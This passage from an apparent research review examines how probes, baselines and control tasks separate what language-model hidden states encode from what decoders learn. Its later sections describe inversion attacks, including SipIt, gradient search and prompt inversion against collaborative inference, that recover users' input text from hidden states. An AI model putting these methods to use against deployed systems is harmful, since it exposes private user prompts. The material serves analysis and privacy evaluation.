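Training might find a somewhat better matrix than this one, but the pattern should be similar. When the trace is faint, the lookup probe can recover the real tokens only because their hidden states are arranged like the embeddings, so high selectivity is evidence of that shared arrangement. When the trace is strong, W can also memorise the shuffle, and selectivity is low even though the tokens are very easy to read. Selectivity could therefore rise with depth simply because the trace gets weaker, so a higher value in a later layer wouldn't mean that the layer represents tokens better.

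Recovery here also depends on the candidate set. At BERT-base's sizes, this W would recover just over half of the shuffled tokens when choosing from the full vocabulary, even with no noise from context. It would recover about 96% when choosing among 58 candidates.

Two details of the shuffle can distort the result. Common and rare tokens can have embeddings of different lengths, so giving "the" the vector of a rare token might hurt the probe for reasons unrelated to memorising. Shuffling only among tokens of similar frequency would reduce this problem. Drawing each new name independently, as Hewitt and Liang drew their tags, instead of using a permutation could also distort the result, because about 63% of tokens would share a name with at least one other token. A free-row probe would then need a single row that picks out, say, both "dog" and "plasma". Its selectivity could be above zero,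 but it would measure the difficulty of merging unrelated tokens, which the original task never requires.

### Control accuracy depends on the hidden states too

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that the control task can contradict another common check. Their method trains up to 200 artificial input vectors, places them before the text, and has the model itself output the tag as its next token, so it needs no separate classifier. They compared this method with linear and MLP probes on GPT-2 Small.

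On the random tags, prompting scored 74.5%, the MLP 69.6% and the linear probe 48.8%. Prompting also had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe, so the control task suggests that prompting learned the most on its own. Li and colleagues then ran the same test on a GPT-2 with random weights, and those results suggest instead that prompting learned the least. It scored only 7.7% on the random tags, barely more than the 6.6% that comes from always giving the most common tag, while the MLP scored 45.7% and the linear probe 35.8%.

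Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Their results contradict the usual assumption that accuracy on random tags measures only the probe's ability to memorise. If it did, the probe should learn the tags equally well from any hidden states.

The objection seems right, since the task requires a probe to identify a word before it can look up the word's tag. The size of the effect is less certain, because all the methods had only one pass through the training data, and some may simply have learned slowly from random features. Untrained networks also don't always make words harder to identify. Hewitt and Liang's made them easier to identify, perhaps because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors.

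A control can still be informative if it targets a single shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They trained linear probes to predict from a hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. Hidden states from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe might do well by using only the hidden state's position in the reasoning.

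The first control gave all the hidden states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by reading the position. The second kept the real labels but shuffled them among hidden states at the same position, so a probe could learn only how often each position succeeds. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with the first control and 0.552 with the second. Success rates by position therefore explain only a small part of the probes' performance.

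The second control would adapt well to neighbour recovery. We could take all the hidden states at "bit" and shuffle their preceding-word labels. A probe trained on the shuffled pairs could learn only which words tend to come before "bit", so any higher accuracy on the real pairs would have to come from the hidden states. The same shuffle would change nothing in same-position recovery, because every hidden state at "bit" has the same label.

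### Simple probes or the best probe available

Hewitt and Liang found linear probes the most selective, which supports a long-standing preference for simple probes. The usual argument is that a simple probe can compute little itself, so its success shows that the information is easy to access. Barez and colleagues still recommend the least expressive probe that works, unless there is a reason to use a more complex one.

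*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) bases the choice of probe on a symmetry instead. It argues that a family of probes should be stable under affine changes to the hidden states, meaning an invertible linear map plus a constant. For example, if every hidden state is rotated, some probe in the family should do as well on the rotated states as another did on the originals. Looking up the nearest embedding with no training fails this test, because a rotation would move the hidden states away from their tokens' embeddings. Linear probes pass, and so do MLPs, since their first layer can undo the change, so this condition alone doesn't decide between them.

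For token recovery, the preference for simplicity favours a linear map with embedding lookup over the much larger free-row linear probe.

On the other side, a 2020 paper on information theory by Pimentel and colleagues recommends using the best probe available. They rejected the distinction between hidden states encoding a property and the probe learning the task. If the goal is to measure mutual information, they argued, the two are the same, since a probe can only learn to predict the property from information in the hidden states.

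They also criticised the control task directly. A lookup table with no trained weights can solve it nearly perfectly by returning each word's tag from the training data, and the most common tag for any new word. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is a large part of knowing a language. Random tags also remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task.

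Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP labelled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plurals more often than the linear probe did. They suspected that the MLP was combining clues in ways that misrepresent what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP was more accurate overall, so the linear probe gives a larger number of misleading answers. This reply is fair if the aim is to measure information, but it doesn't address Hewitt and Liang's concern about what kind of structure the hidden states have.

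Even the best probe measures information imperfectly. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT appeared to contain more information about parts of speech than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In several others it appeared to contain less, which should be impossible if BERT's vectors determine the word. With limited training data, the probes had failed to extract everything.

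For token recovery, following this advice means enlarging the decoder until it recovers nearly every token. That is the right approach for a privacy test, which measures what a capable attacker could recover, but it reveals little about how a layer stores its tokens.

### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argued in *Pareto Probing* (2020) that representations should be judged by both the accuracy and the simplicity of their probes. To show the problem with relying on simplicity alone, they probed a one-hot encoding, a vector with a 1 in the word's slot and 0 everywhere else. With simple enough probes, it appeared to contain more grammatical information than BERT, because a word's identity is usually the best single clue to its part of speech. In token recovery, the one-hot encoding is the answer itself, so judging representations by the simplest successful probe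 would always rank the raw input above every layer.

They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping each probe for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Their measures of complexity include the rank of the weight matrix and the share of a shuffled training set that the probe can memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's, this shuffling mixes the labels of individual examples, so two occurrences of "dog" can have different labels. A free-row probe can't fit these labels by reordering its rows, so the test is a usable measure of how much a token probe can memorise.

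Rank could be especially informative for token recovery. In the simplified model, a probe limited to k dimensions recovers about two in three tokens when

k ≈ 2 ln V · (1 + (r/a)²)

With V = 32,000, this is about 100 dimensions when a/r is 0.5 and about 2,100 when it is 0.1. A full-size probe would recover at least 98% of tokens in both cases. Plotting recovery against rank could therefore reveal a large difference between two layers that look almost the same on an ordinary recovery curve.

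### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it in one number, the description length. Suppose two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. The description length is the number of bits this takes, including those needed to convey the probe.

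In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both people train the same probe on everything sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. If there are K possible labels and the first block contains t₁ of them, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state)

The sum covers all the later labels, and p comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks. A probe that predicts well after seeing little data gives a shorter code than one that needs most of the data, even if both reach the same final accuracy.

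Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a two-layer MLP. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was nearly twice as long. Across ten probe settings at that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. This method also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, it kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers of the probe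 for the real tags, and 214 and 137 in the probe for the random tags.

*Pareto Probing* objects that this second kind of code depends on a prior, an assumption made in advance about which weights are likely, and that a researcher could choose a prior that favours a particular probe. The online code doesn't need an explicit prior, but it depends on the training procedure and the block sizes.

In token recovery, description length can't make the shuffled control informative, because a free-row probe has the same code length under any reordering of the token names. But it can distinguish free rows from embedding lookup. Under Zipf's law, a sample of 428,000 positions, the size that Feucht and colleagues used, would contain about 28,000 different tokens for Llama-2-7b. A free-row probe can't predict a token that it hasn't seen, so each first appearance adds at least about 15 bits to the code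 length, or about one bit per position across the whole sample. A lookup probe could avoid much of this added length.

### Matching the probe to the model

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the model's architecture should determine how strong a probe is. To measure how much information a component could extract from its input, it uses a probe with exactly the same form as that component. By this standard, a linear probe is right for the final layer, because most language models end in a linear map and a softmax, but other parts of the model need other probes.

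They tested the idea on grammar with a probe that had the structure of an attention head but newly trained weights. English sentences contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their grammatical structure, and the probe extracted 28.0 of them from BERT's best layer. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier work, extracted 23.

For token recovery, we would first have to choose which component might read the token. In Llama-2-7b, each attention head reads the hidden state through matrices of rank 128. By the rank formula above, one head could pick the token out of the whole vocabulary only if a/r were at least about 0.44, whereas a full-size linear probe needs only 0.07. A high recovery rate from a full-size probe can therefore overstate what a single head could use. But a head may only need to distinguish a few kinds of token, and a layer has 32 heads, so the limit is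 less strict than these figures suggest. The MLP inside each layer reads all 4,096 dimensions, so a probe that matches it should be an MLP with the same number of hidden units.

A matched probe still measures what a component could extract, which is an upper limit on what it does extract. The difference may be large in BERT. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights of BERT's own attention heads in place of newly trained ones, no single head produced anything close to the grammatical structure that the probe found. They noted that the heads might each use part of the information.

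## Baselines that separate the probe, the context and the model's training

A baseline replaces the trained model's hidden states with a more limited input, such as a token's embedding, the output of an untrained model or the surrounding words. It keeps the original labels, whereas a control task replaces the labels and keeps the hidden states. If the recovery rate barely drops with the baseline input, the trained model's hidden states aren't needed to explain it. Each baseline can rule out a different alternative explanation, and a baseline that is informative for recovering neighbouring tokens can be useless for recovering the token at the same position.

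### Frequent tokens and the embedding layer

The weakest baseline always guesses the most common token, so beating it shows only that the decoder has learned more than which token is most frequent. Researchers can keep this baseline's accuracy low by excluding very common words from the targets. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes to identify a word near the current one, using only target words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in their newspaper text. That left about 1,000 possible answers, and always guessing the most common one would be right at most about 1% of the time.

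A probe can guess nearby words by identifying the current token and learning what usually surrounds it. For instance, "dog" often comes before "bit". Running the same probe on the embedding layer measures how much accuracy it gains this way, because no information has moved between positions yet. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, ran this comparison on BERT-base with an MLP that had 64 hidden units and 8,282 possible words. From the embeddings, the MLP correctly predicted nearby words 6% to 12% of the time. It predicted the next word 62.3% of the time from layer 3, and the previous word 51.2% from layer 2. At least 50 points of the next-word accuracy therefore depend on information that attention brought in. For words three positions away, accuracy rose only from 5.9% to 14.7%.

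In same-position recovery, the embedding layer contains the answer, so probe accuracy there sets a ceiling for later layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann's MLP recovered only about 85% of words from the embeddings of BERT and ELMo. It was trained on 43,124 examples covering thousands of words, so many words appeared rarely or never in its training data. Most of the missing 15 points probably come from the probe and its training data, so we should compare later layers with 85% rather than 100%. Accuracy was 81.5% at ELMo's first layer, a loss of less than four points, and 72.9% at its second.

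### Untrained models

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one of the same architecture tests whether recovery depends on anything the model learned. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs on language modelling, translation, generating the next sentence and reproducing the input. They compared these with LSTMs with random weights, using an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units. The probe recovered nearby words better from the untrained LSTMs than from any trained one.

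Even on networks trained to reproduce their input, the MLP recovered words less well than on untrained ones. The trained networks reproduced their input almost perfectly, so their hidden states must still have contained the words. Training had probably rearranged those states in a way that suited the network's own output layers better than the MLP.

Probes on the same untrained networks also did surprisingly well on grammar. The table gives their accuracy in percent on the first LSTM layer. Supertags are a set of 1,327 detailed labels for a word's grammatical role. The trained network is a language model that reads in both directions.

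| Source of the prediction | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% of data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Trained LSTM | 96.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

Zhang and Bowman suggested that, with plenty of training data, the probe identifies the neighbouring words and memorises which tags go with which combinations. With 1% of the data, it has too few combinations to learn from, and its accuracy on the untrained network falls below the word-by-word baseline. On the trained network, its part-of-speech accuracy barely drops, even though neighbouring words are harder to recover there than from the untrained network. The trained network's hidden states must therefore contain something more general than word identities.

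Architecture alone can also produce a pattern across layers. In both trained and untrained LSTMs, probes recovered immediate neighbours better from the first layer and more distant words better from the second. A similar pattern in a trained transformer isn't evidence of learning unless an untrained one lacks it.

In same-position recovery, a probe can hardly score higher on a trained transformer than on an untrained one, because the untrained model is almost certainly injective too and its activations should retain strong information about each token. A lower score on the trained model is more informative, because training must have caused the difference. For example, Feucht and colleagues found that recovery drops at the ends of names, which is very unlikely to happen in an untrained Llama because it has not learned where names end.

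Zhang and Bowman's result for neighbouring words may not carry over to transformers. An LSTM passes its state from word to word, so recent words tend to affect the state most, even with random weights. Untrained attention tends to average over all earlier positions about equally, so in a text of 100 tokens the previous token contributes only about 1% of a head's output. A trained transformer could easily retain more information about the previous token than an untrained one.

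The baseline's results also depend on which weights are random. Randomising only the layers and keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the layers learned. Kunz and Kuhlmann describe this baseline from earlier work on ELMo. Randomising the embeddings as well removes similarities between related words, such as "dog" and "dogs", and this can make tokens easier to tell apart.

### What the context predicts

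None of these baselines measures how many tokens a decoder could have guessed from the surrounding text. Measuring that requires a predictor that is given the context but not the target token. For a left-to-right model, the predictor should be given only the preceding tokens, because the hidden state doesn't depend on later ones.

Suppose that a decoder recovers 80 of 100 tokens and the context alone predicts 50. Subtracting gives a difference of 30, but the two scores are compatible with quite different situations:

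| Of the 50 tokens that context predicts, the decoder recovers | Of the 50 that context misses, the decoder recovers | Tokens that at least one gets right | Gain over context alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 (60%) | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 (80%) | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | 50 (100%) | 100 | 50 |

The middle row is what we would expect if the decoder's errors were unrelated to how predictable a token is. In the last row, the decoder recovers every token that the context can't predict, and subtraction understates this by 20 points. The simplest remedy is to report the decoder's accuracy separately for the tokens that the context predictor gets wrong. The context score shows only how many tokens the decoder could have guessed, so even in the first row it may not have guessed the 50 predictable ones.

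Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a more general remedy. Let h be the hidden state, B the baseline's vector, and Perf a probe's score on held-out data. The usual comparison is

Perf(h) − Perf(B)

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the probe receives both vectors side by side. The second probe gets zeros in place of the hidden state, so both probes have the same number of weights. The hidden state only needs to supply what B lacks. If we measure Perf by negative cross-entropy, the result estimates the usable information that h adds to B.

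In the example above, the combined probe would score 80, 90 or 100 if it always used whichever source was right. In practice it may do worse, or it may do better because the two sources together can identify a word that neither identifies alone. If the context narrows the word to "dog" or "cat" and the hidden state narrows it to "dog" or "fog", only "dog" fits both.

Hewitt and colleagues tested linear probes for parts of speech, using the embedding layer as the baseline. When they subtracted the baseline's result from each layer's, ELMo's first layer added 0.20 bits and its second added 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20, removing most of the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, conditional probing showed that the apparent decay of part-of-speech information in the upper layers affected only information already available from the embeddings. This decay largely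 reflected word identity becoming harder to read. For named entities and sentiment, conditional probing changed the results little.

For token recovery, the right baseline B depends on the target. If the target is the token at the same position, its embedding is useless as B because it gives away the answer. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at the previous position would work well. In "The dog bit", the hidden state at "dog" contains information about "The dog" but not about "bit", and training has shaped it to predict the next word. For neighbour recovery, such as recovering "dog" from the hidden state at "bit", the embedding of "bit" is a sensible B. The gain then measures what the hidden state adds about "dog" beyond what the word "bit" alone suggests.

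### Withheld tokens and unfamiliar text

A probe may also succeed by memorising a separate pattern for each token in its training data. Testing it on unseen tokens would reveal this, but such tokens are usually rare, and their rarity alone could explain a low score. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) avoids this problem by randomly splitting the training sentences in half and training the probe on one half. It then compares accuracy on words that occur only in that half with accuracy on words that occur only in the other. Because the split is random, the two groups of words have similar frequencies. The comparison leaves out most common words because they occur in both halves, and a word found in ten sentences has only about a 1 in 500 chance of landing entirely in one half.

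The paper applied this test to part-of-speech probes on a transformer that translates Czech into English. With 30,000 training sentences, a linear probe on the encoder's output scored 95.8% on seen words and 95.9% on unseen words, so it showed no measurable memorisation. An MLP scored 97.7% and 96.1%, respectively. Memorisation mattered much more on static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. The linear probe's gap between seen and unseen words was 5.4 points on these embeddings, and 24.1 points with only 50 training sentences.

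In token recovery, this test makes sense only for probes with embedding lookup, because free-row probes fail on withheld tokens at any layer. Researchers should leave withheld tokens out of the lookup probe's candidate set during training and restore them for the test. Otherwise, these tokens are always wrong answers during training, and the probe learns to map hidden states away from their embeddings. If the probe recovers withheld tokens about as well as comparable seen tokens, it has learned a general relation between hidden states and embeddings.

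Testing the probe on text from another domain helps check whether it relies on regularities of its training corpus. A probe trained and tested on court rulings can learn to favor "plaintiff" whenever the hidden state indicates legal text. But recovery could also drop in a new domain because the text contains tokens that were rare in the probe's training data. Running the context predictor on both domains would help separate these causes.

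Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, found an analogous problem in a transformer that predicts values in tables. They generated datasets from the rule z = αx + βy, varying α and β, and tried to recover α and β from the hidden states. Probes succeeded when the model processed all the datasets together, but failed when it processed each one separately and the researchers pooled the results. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the successful probes recognised which dataset a row came from and looked up its α and β. However, the failed probes also received the hidden states of an entire dataset at once and had far fewer examples to learn from, which may also explain their failure. A standard held-out split would not have exposed such a lookup, because rows from every dataset appeared in both the training and test sets.

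### Decoders built from a theory

The clearest way to show that a decoder hasn't learned the task is to fix all its weights before it is given any hidden state paired with the right token. If we then rename the tokens at random, the decoder's answers stay the same and its score falls to chance, whereas a trained probe could learn the new names. What the fixed decoder recovers under the real names must therefore come from how the hidden states are arranged, apart from any built-in preference for common tokens. Nearest-neighbour lookup in the embedding matrix meets this condition, but BERT's own output layer doesn't, because it was trained to restore original tokens during pretraining.

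*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* comes closer to this ideal than an ordinary probe. Its theory is the tensor product representation described earlier, in which a hidden state is a sum of words bound to roles. The paper used 77 occupations and five verbs in sentences like "the carpenter will see the magician". It trained an encoder to reproduce a model's vector for a sentence from its words and roles:

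h = W · vec(Σ fᵢ rᵢᵀ) + b

Here fᵢ is a word's vector, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and vec flattens the matrix into a single vector. The paper derived a linear probe for each role from this equation, without training it to classify. The probe subtracts b, approximately inverts W, isolates the word in the chosen role and compares it with every word's vector f.

On EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the trained probe for the subject scored 99.8% and the constructed probe 100%. On ModernBERT, they scored 99.3% and 89.6%. The paper also tested small recurrent networks that reverse six-token sequences. One, a GRU, reversed every test sequence correctly, so its hidden state must contain all six tokens. Yet the trained linear probe identified the first token only 58.7% of the time, and the constructed one 57.3%. For an LSTM, the constructed probe scored 75.6% and the trained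 one 65.9%, so training hadn't found the best linear probe.

These probes still use labels. The encoder learned from 23,717 sentences with known words, and the paper tuned the inversion on 128 examples with the correct answers. The encoder could also adapt to renamed words by learning their vectors under the new names. The constructed probe therefore shows that the hidden states fit a simple formula, but unlike a fully fixed decoder, it doesn't rule out learning from labels.

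The formula also allows the same word to make unrelated contributions in different roles. In the sentence-embedding models, word vectors have 128 dimensions and there are only 82 words, so the encoder has room to do this for "carpenter" as subject and "carpenter" as object. Accurate probes are therefore evidence that the contributions of the three roles combine by addition, but not that the roles share a representation of each word.

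A separate test provides better evidence of sharing. The encoder was trained without seven nouns in the subject position and seven others in the object position, then tested on sentences containing those combinations. It accounted for 95.1% of the variance in the vectors on average, compared with 97.3% for familiar combinations. The encoder must have learned much of what "professor" contributes as a subject from sentences where the word was the object.

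### When token identity is the shortcut

Because tokens are so easy to recover, they can explain the success of probes for other properties. A probe that appears to find grammar in a hidden state may be recovering the words and learning the grammar from its own training data. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines can't do so. The embedding-layer baseline has no information about the neighbouring words, and the random-label baseline tests only memorisation. An untrained model does contain information about the neighbours, but a probe may do better on a trained model only because that model represents them in a form that is easier to use.

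Kunz and Kuhlmann also found that restricting a probe to few training examples doesn't reliably show what a layer encodes. When they trained probes to name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's embedding layer gave better results than layer 6 with up to 1,024 examples, although a probe should need few examples at layer 6 if that layer encoded the relations directly. They suggest that embeddings make easy clues, such as the word "the", quicker to memorise. Vector length also mattered. Repeating ELMo's word embeddings to double their length put them ahead of its first layer for training sets of up to 2,048 examples, although the repetition added no information.

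The hypothesis also suggests another explanation for the popular finding that lower layers handle parts of speech and higher layers handle sentence structure. In BERT, a word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover at layers 2 and 3, and words two or three positions away at layers 5 and 6. Probes for local properties might do best at early layers only because the nearest words are easiest to recover there.

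The strict form of the hypothesis fits poorly with Zhang and Bowman's LSTM results, in which training improved tagging but made neighbouring words harder to identify. A looser version could still hold because, as Kunz and Kuhlmann point out, a probe that can't identify the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, which is often just as useful.

The shortcut can involve numbers as well as words. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave their model the rule z = a·b + c. They found that a linear probe could read a·b and took this as evidence that the model computes the product first. The values of a and b were also readable. If a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of the two accounts for 86% of the variance in their product, so a linear probe could score well even if the model never multiplied them. If the values are spread evenly around zero, a weighted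 sum accounts for none of the variance.

Test data can rule out word overlap as a shortcut by changing the meaning while keeping most words the same. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that embedding models were almost perfect at separating paraphrases from distractors when the distractor named a different person or thing. They did much worse when the distractor kept nearly the same words and changed only an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The first test alone would have made the models seem much better at representing meaning.

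Another approach is to train and test the probe on different words. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* built sequences from patterns such as ABBA, using "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. It trained linear probes to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested them in the other, so the probes couldn't rely on memorised words. As a control, it trained probes to name the last visible token. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the pattern probes transferred best between vocabularies and the token was hardest to recover.

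The change of vocabulary is the stronger of these two controls. The token probes had only 120 sequences per vocabulary, and they took layer updates as input rather than whole hidden states.

The appropriate baseline for the pattern probes is also 50%, rather than the 17% expected from guessing among six patterns. The patterns were AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB, and each sequence ended with the first three tokens of a new example, which narrow the answer to two patterns. A probe that detected only which of those three tokens matched, and nothing about the earlier examples, would therefore be right half the time in either vocabulary.

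## Stronger decoders: searching with the model and describing activations in words

A decoder that has a copy of the model can check its guesses by running the model on each candidate text and comparing the result with the observed hidden state. It keeps the closest match. Such decoders recover nearly every token from layers where trained probes miss many, but their success reveals less about how a layer stores its tokens. Language models that describe hidden states in English are also powerful decoders, and it is even harder to tell where their answers came from.

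### Searching one token at a time

SipIt, the search algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues based on their injectivity theorem, recovers a text from left to right. Suppose a toy model has three tokens with these embeddings:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (0, 1)
- c = (−1, 0)

At each position, the model adds half of the previous token's embedding to the current one. The hidden text is "a b", so the decoder receives (1, 0) at the first position and (0.5, 1) at the second.

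SipIt starts by running the model on each token alone. Only "a" produces (1, 0), so it keeps "a" and tries all three tokens after it:

| Candidate text | Hidden state at the second position | Distance from (0.5, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a a | (1.5, 0) | 1.41 |
| a b | (0.5, 1) | 0 |
| a c | (−0.5, 0) | 1.41 |

The search needs the model's weights up to the observed layer. It also needs the hidden state at every position, because it uses each one to choose a token before moving to the next. A wrong choice usually becomes apparent later. If the decoder had chosen "c" first, every continuation would have been at least 1 away from the second hidden state.

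SipIt keeps the search short by recovering one token at a time. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, it runs the model on at most about a million candidates, although there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. It usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it tried an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary, or about 270 tokens.

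Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt on 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, and it recovered every token. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. A tenth of the prompts were random token sequences, so familiarity with English can't explain the result. They also proved that the method still recovers the tokens if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In the toy model's second step, that limit is about 0.7.

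SipIt's success shows that different texts produce different hidden states, but those states could still be arranged as irregularly as random vectors. The search should also work on an untrained transformer. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information isn't the reason when a probe fails, which follows from the theorem, at least up to rounding. They also describe injectivity as a sound foundation for probing. That is less convincing, because a probe depends on how the states are arranged, which the search doesn't measure.

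### Linear proposals and search in GPT-2

*LLM-Attack Suite* measured how well a linear decoder without search recovers tokens from GPT-2 Small after layer six of twelve. It tested three kinds of text and compared each score with a baseline that always guesses the most common token:

| Text | Baseline | Linear decoder | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) | 2.64% | 63.25% | 60.6 points |
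| Source code | 20.31% | 64.94% | 44.6 points |
| Synthetic clinical notes from templates | 6.25% | 100% | 93.8 points |

The decoder did slightly better on code than on Wikipedia, but its margin over the baseline was 16 points smaller. Its perfect score on the clinical notes is harder to interpret, because most tokens in text written from templates can be predicted from the surrounding words, which this baseline doesn't use. A predictor given only those words might have done very well on the notes, so most of the 94-point margin could reflect how regular they are.

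A separate experiment in the same paper added search. A linear decoder proposed 32 tokens for each position in 32-token Wikipedia passages. The search then ran GPT-2's first six layers on combinations of these proposals, keeping the two best partial texts at each step. It recovered 94.20% of tokens, but only 13.71% of passages were right in every token. The two figures are compatible, because independent errors at this rate would leave

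0.942³² ≈ 0.148

or 14.8% of passages perfect. After layer three, the search recovered 97.39% of tokens and 43.13% of passages, against 42.9% expected from independent errors. Errors that piled up in a few difficult passages would have left more of the others perfect, so there seems to have been little clustering of this kind.

The experiments don't isolate the search's effect on the 31-point difference between 63.25% and 94.20%, because they also differed in other ways, including the data used to fit the decoder.

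### Searching with gradients

Gradient-based inversion adjusts an input vector instead of trying tokens directly. It starts from an arbitrary vector, runs the model, and changes the vector to bring the output closer to the observed hidden state. It then chooses a real token near the final vector.

Słowikowski and Majewski did this one position at a time on GPT-2 Small. They raised the exact-match rate on ten-token prompts from 66.9% to 97.5% by doubling the number of adjustment steps and checking up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000. Since 10,000 tokens is a fifth of the vocabulary, much of the final accuracy comes from search. In a comparison on the same 100 prompts, this version recovered 96% exactly at 30.6 seconds per token, while SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token.

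After choosing a token, the slower method measures how far the model's output is from the observed hidden state. The total mismatch over a prompt was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. The decoder can therefore detect its own errors without the original text, whereas a probe's confidence is only an estimate.

Most of the errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such tokens lie close together, so a small error in the vector can select the wrong one. They conclude that names and technical terms are easier to recover. The explanation is plausible, but they counted errors without dividing by how often each token occurs, and common words have more chances to be decoded wrongly. They also report that 417 of 542 errors were on tokens that begin with a space,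 but most GPT-2 tokens in ordinary English text begin with a space.

Gradient-based inversion also works on much larger models. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, studied systems that split a model's layers between several computers. They recovered 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews from the hidden states of Llama-65B after 60 of its 80 layers. The best earlier method they tested, a trained decoder, reached 22.8%. It received the hidden states only at the start of generation, so its output drifted further from the original as the text got longer.

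Their method adjusts the input vectors for the whole text at once, with a penalty for distance from real token embeddings. Then, at each position, it tests the ten tokens closest to the vector and ten more that a smaller language model, Llama-7B, predicts as likely to come next. With neither the penalty nor the testing step, accuracy was 38%. The penalty alone raised it to 55%, testing alone to 65%, and the two together to 88%. The method recovered only 66% of names and other keywords in full. In one review, it recovered most of the text correctly but returned the flight number "JP650" as "pp250".

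Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, dropped both the penalty and the second language model. They adjusted all the input vectors together and then took the nearest token at each position. They compared several decoders on hidden states from Qwen3-8B after five layers, both unaltered and with the smallest half of the values set to zero:

| Decoder | Unaltered | Half the values set to zero |
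| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to predict tokens from hidden states | 43.1% | 18.6% |
| Qu and colleagues | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Fan and colleagues | 99.5% | 96.6% |

SipIt and the method of Fan and colleagues both scored 99.7% in a separate comparison on shortened prompts. Every decoder in the table used the same hidden states, so the trained decoder's 43% alone does not show that Qwen3-8B loses most of its input within five layers.

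These scores average precision and recall, and they may be higher than ordinary recovery rates because they probably count distinct tokens regardless of position. A reconstruction has as many positions as the original, so counting correct positions would make precision and recall equal. Fan and colleagues report different values for the two, such as 95.7% and 92.3% for the small model Falcon3-1B.

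### What the state, the model and the prior contribute

A decoder that searches can get a token right because of the hidden state, because of what it has of the model, or because the text was likely anyway. If the hidden states contain random noise of size σ in each coordinate, the best decoder would choose the text x with the highest

−‖h − F(x)‖² / 2σ² + log p(x)

Here h stands for the observed hidden states, F(x) for the hidden states that the decoder's copy of the model produces from the text x, and p(x) for the prior, the probability of x before seeing h.

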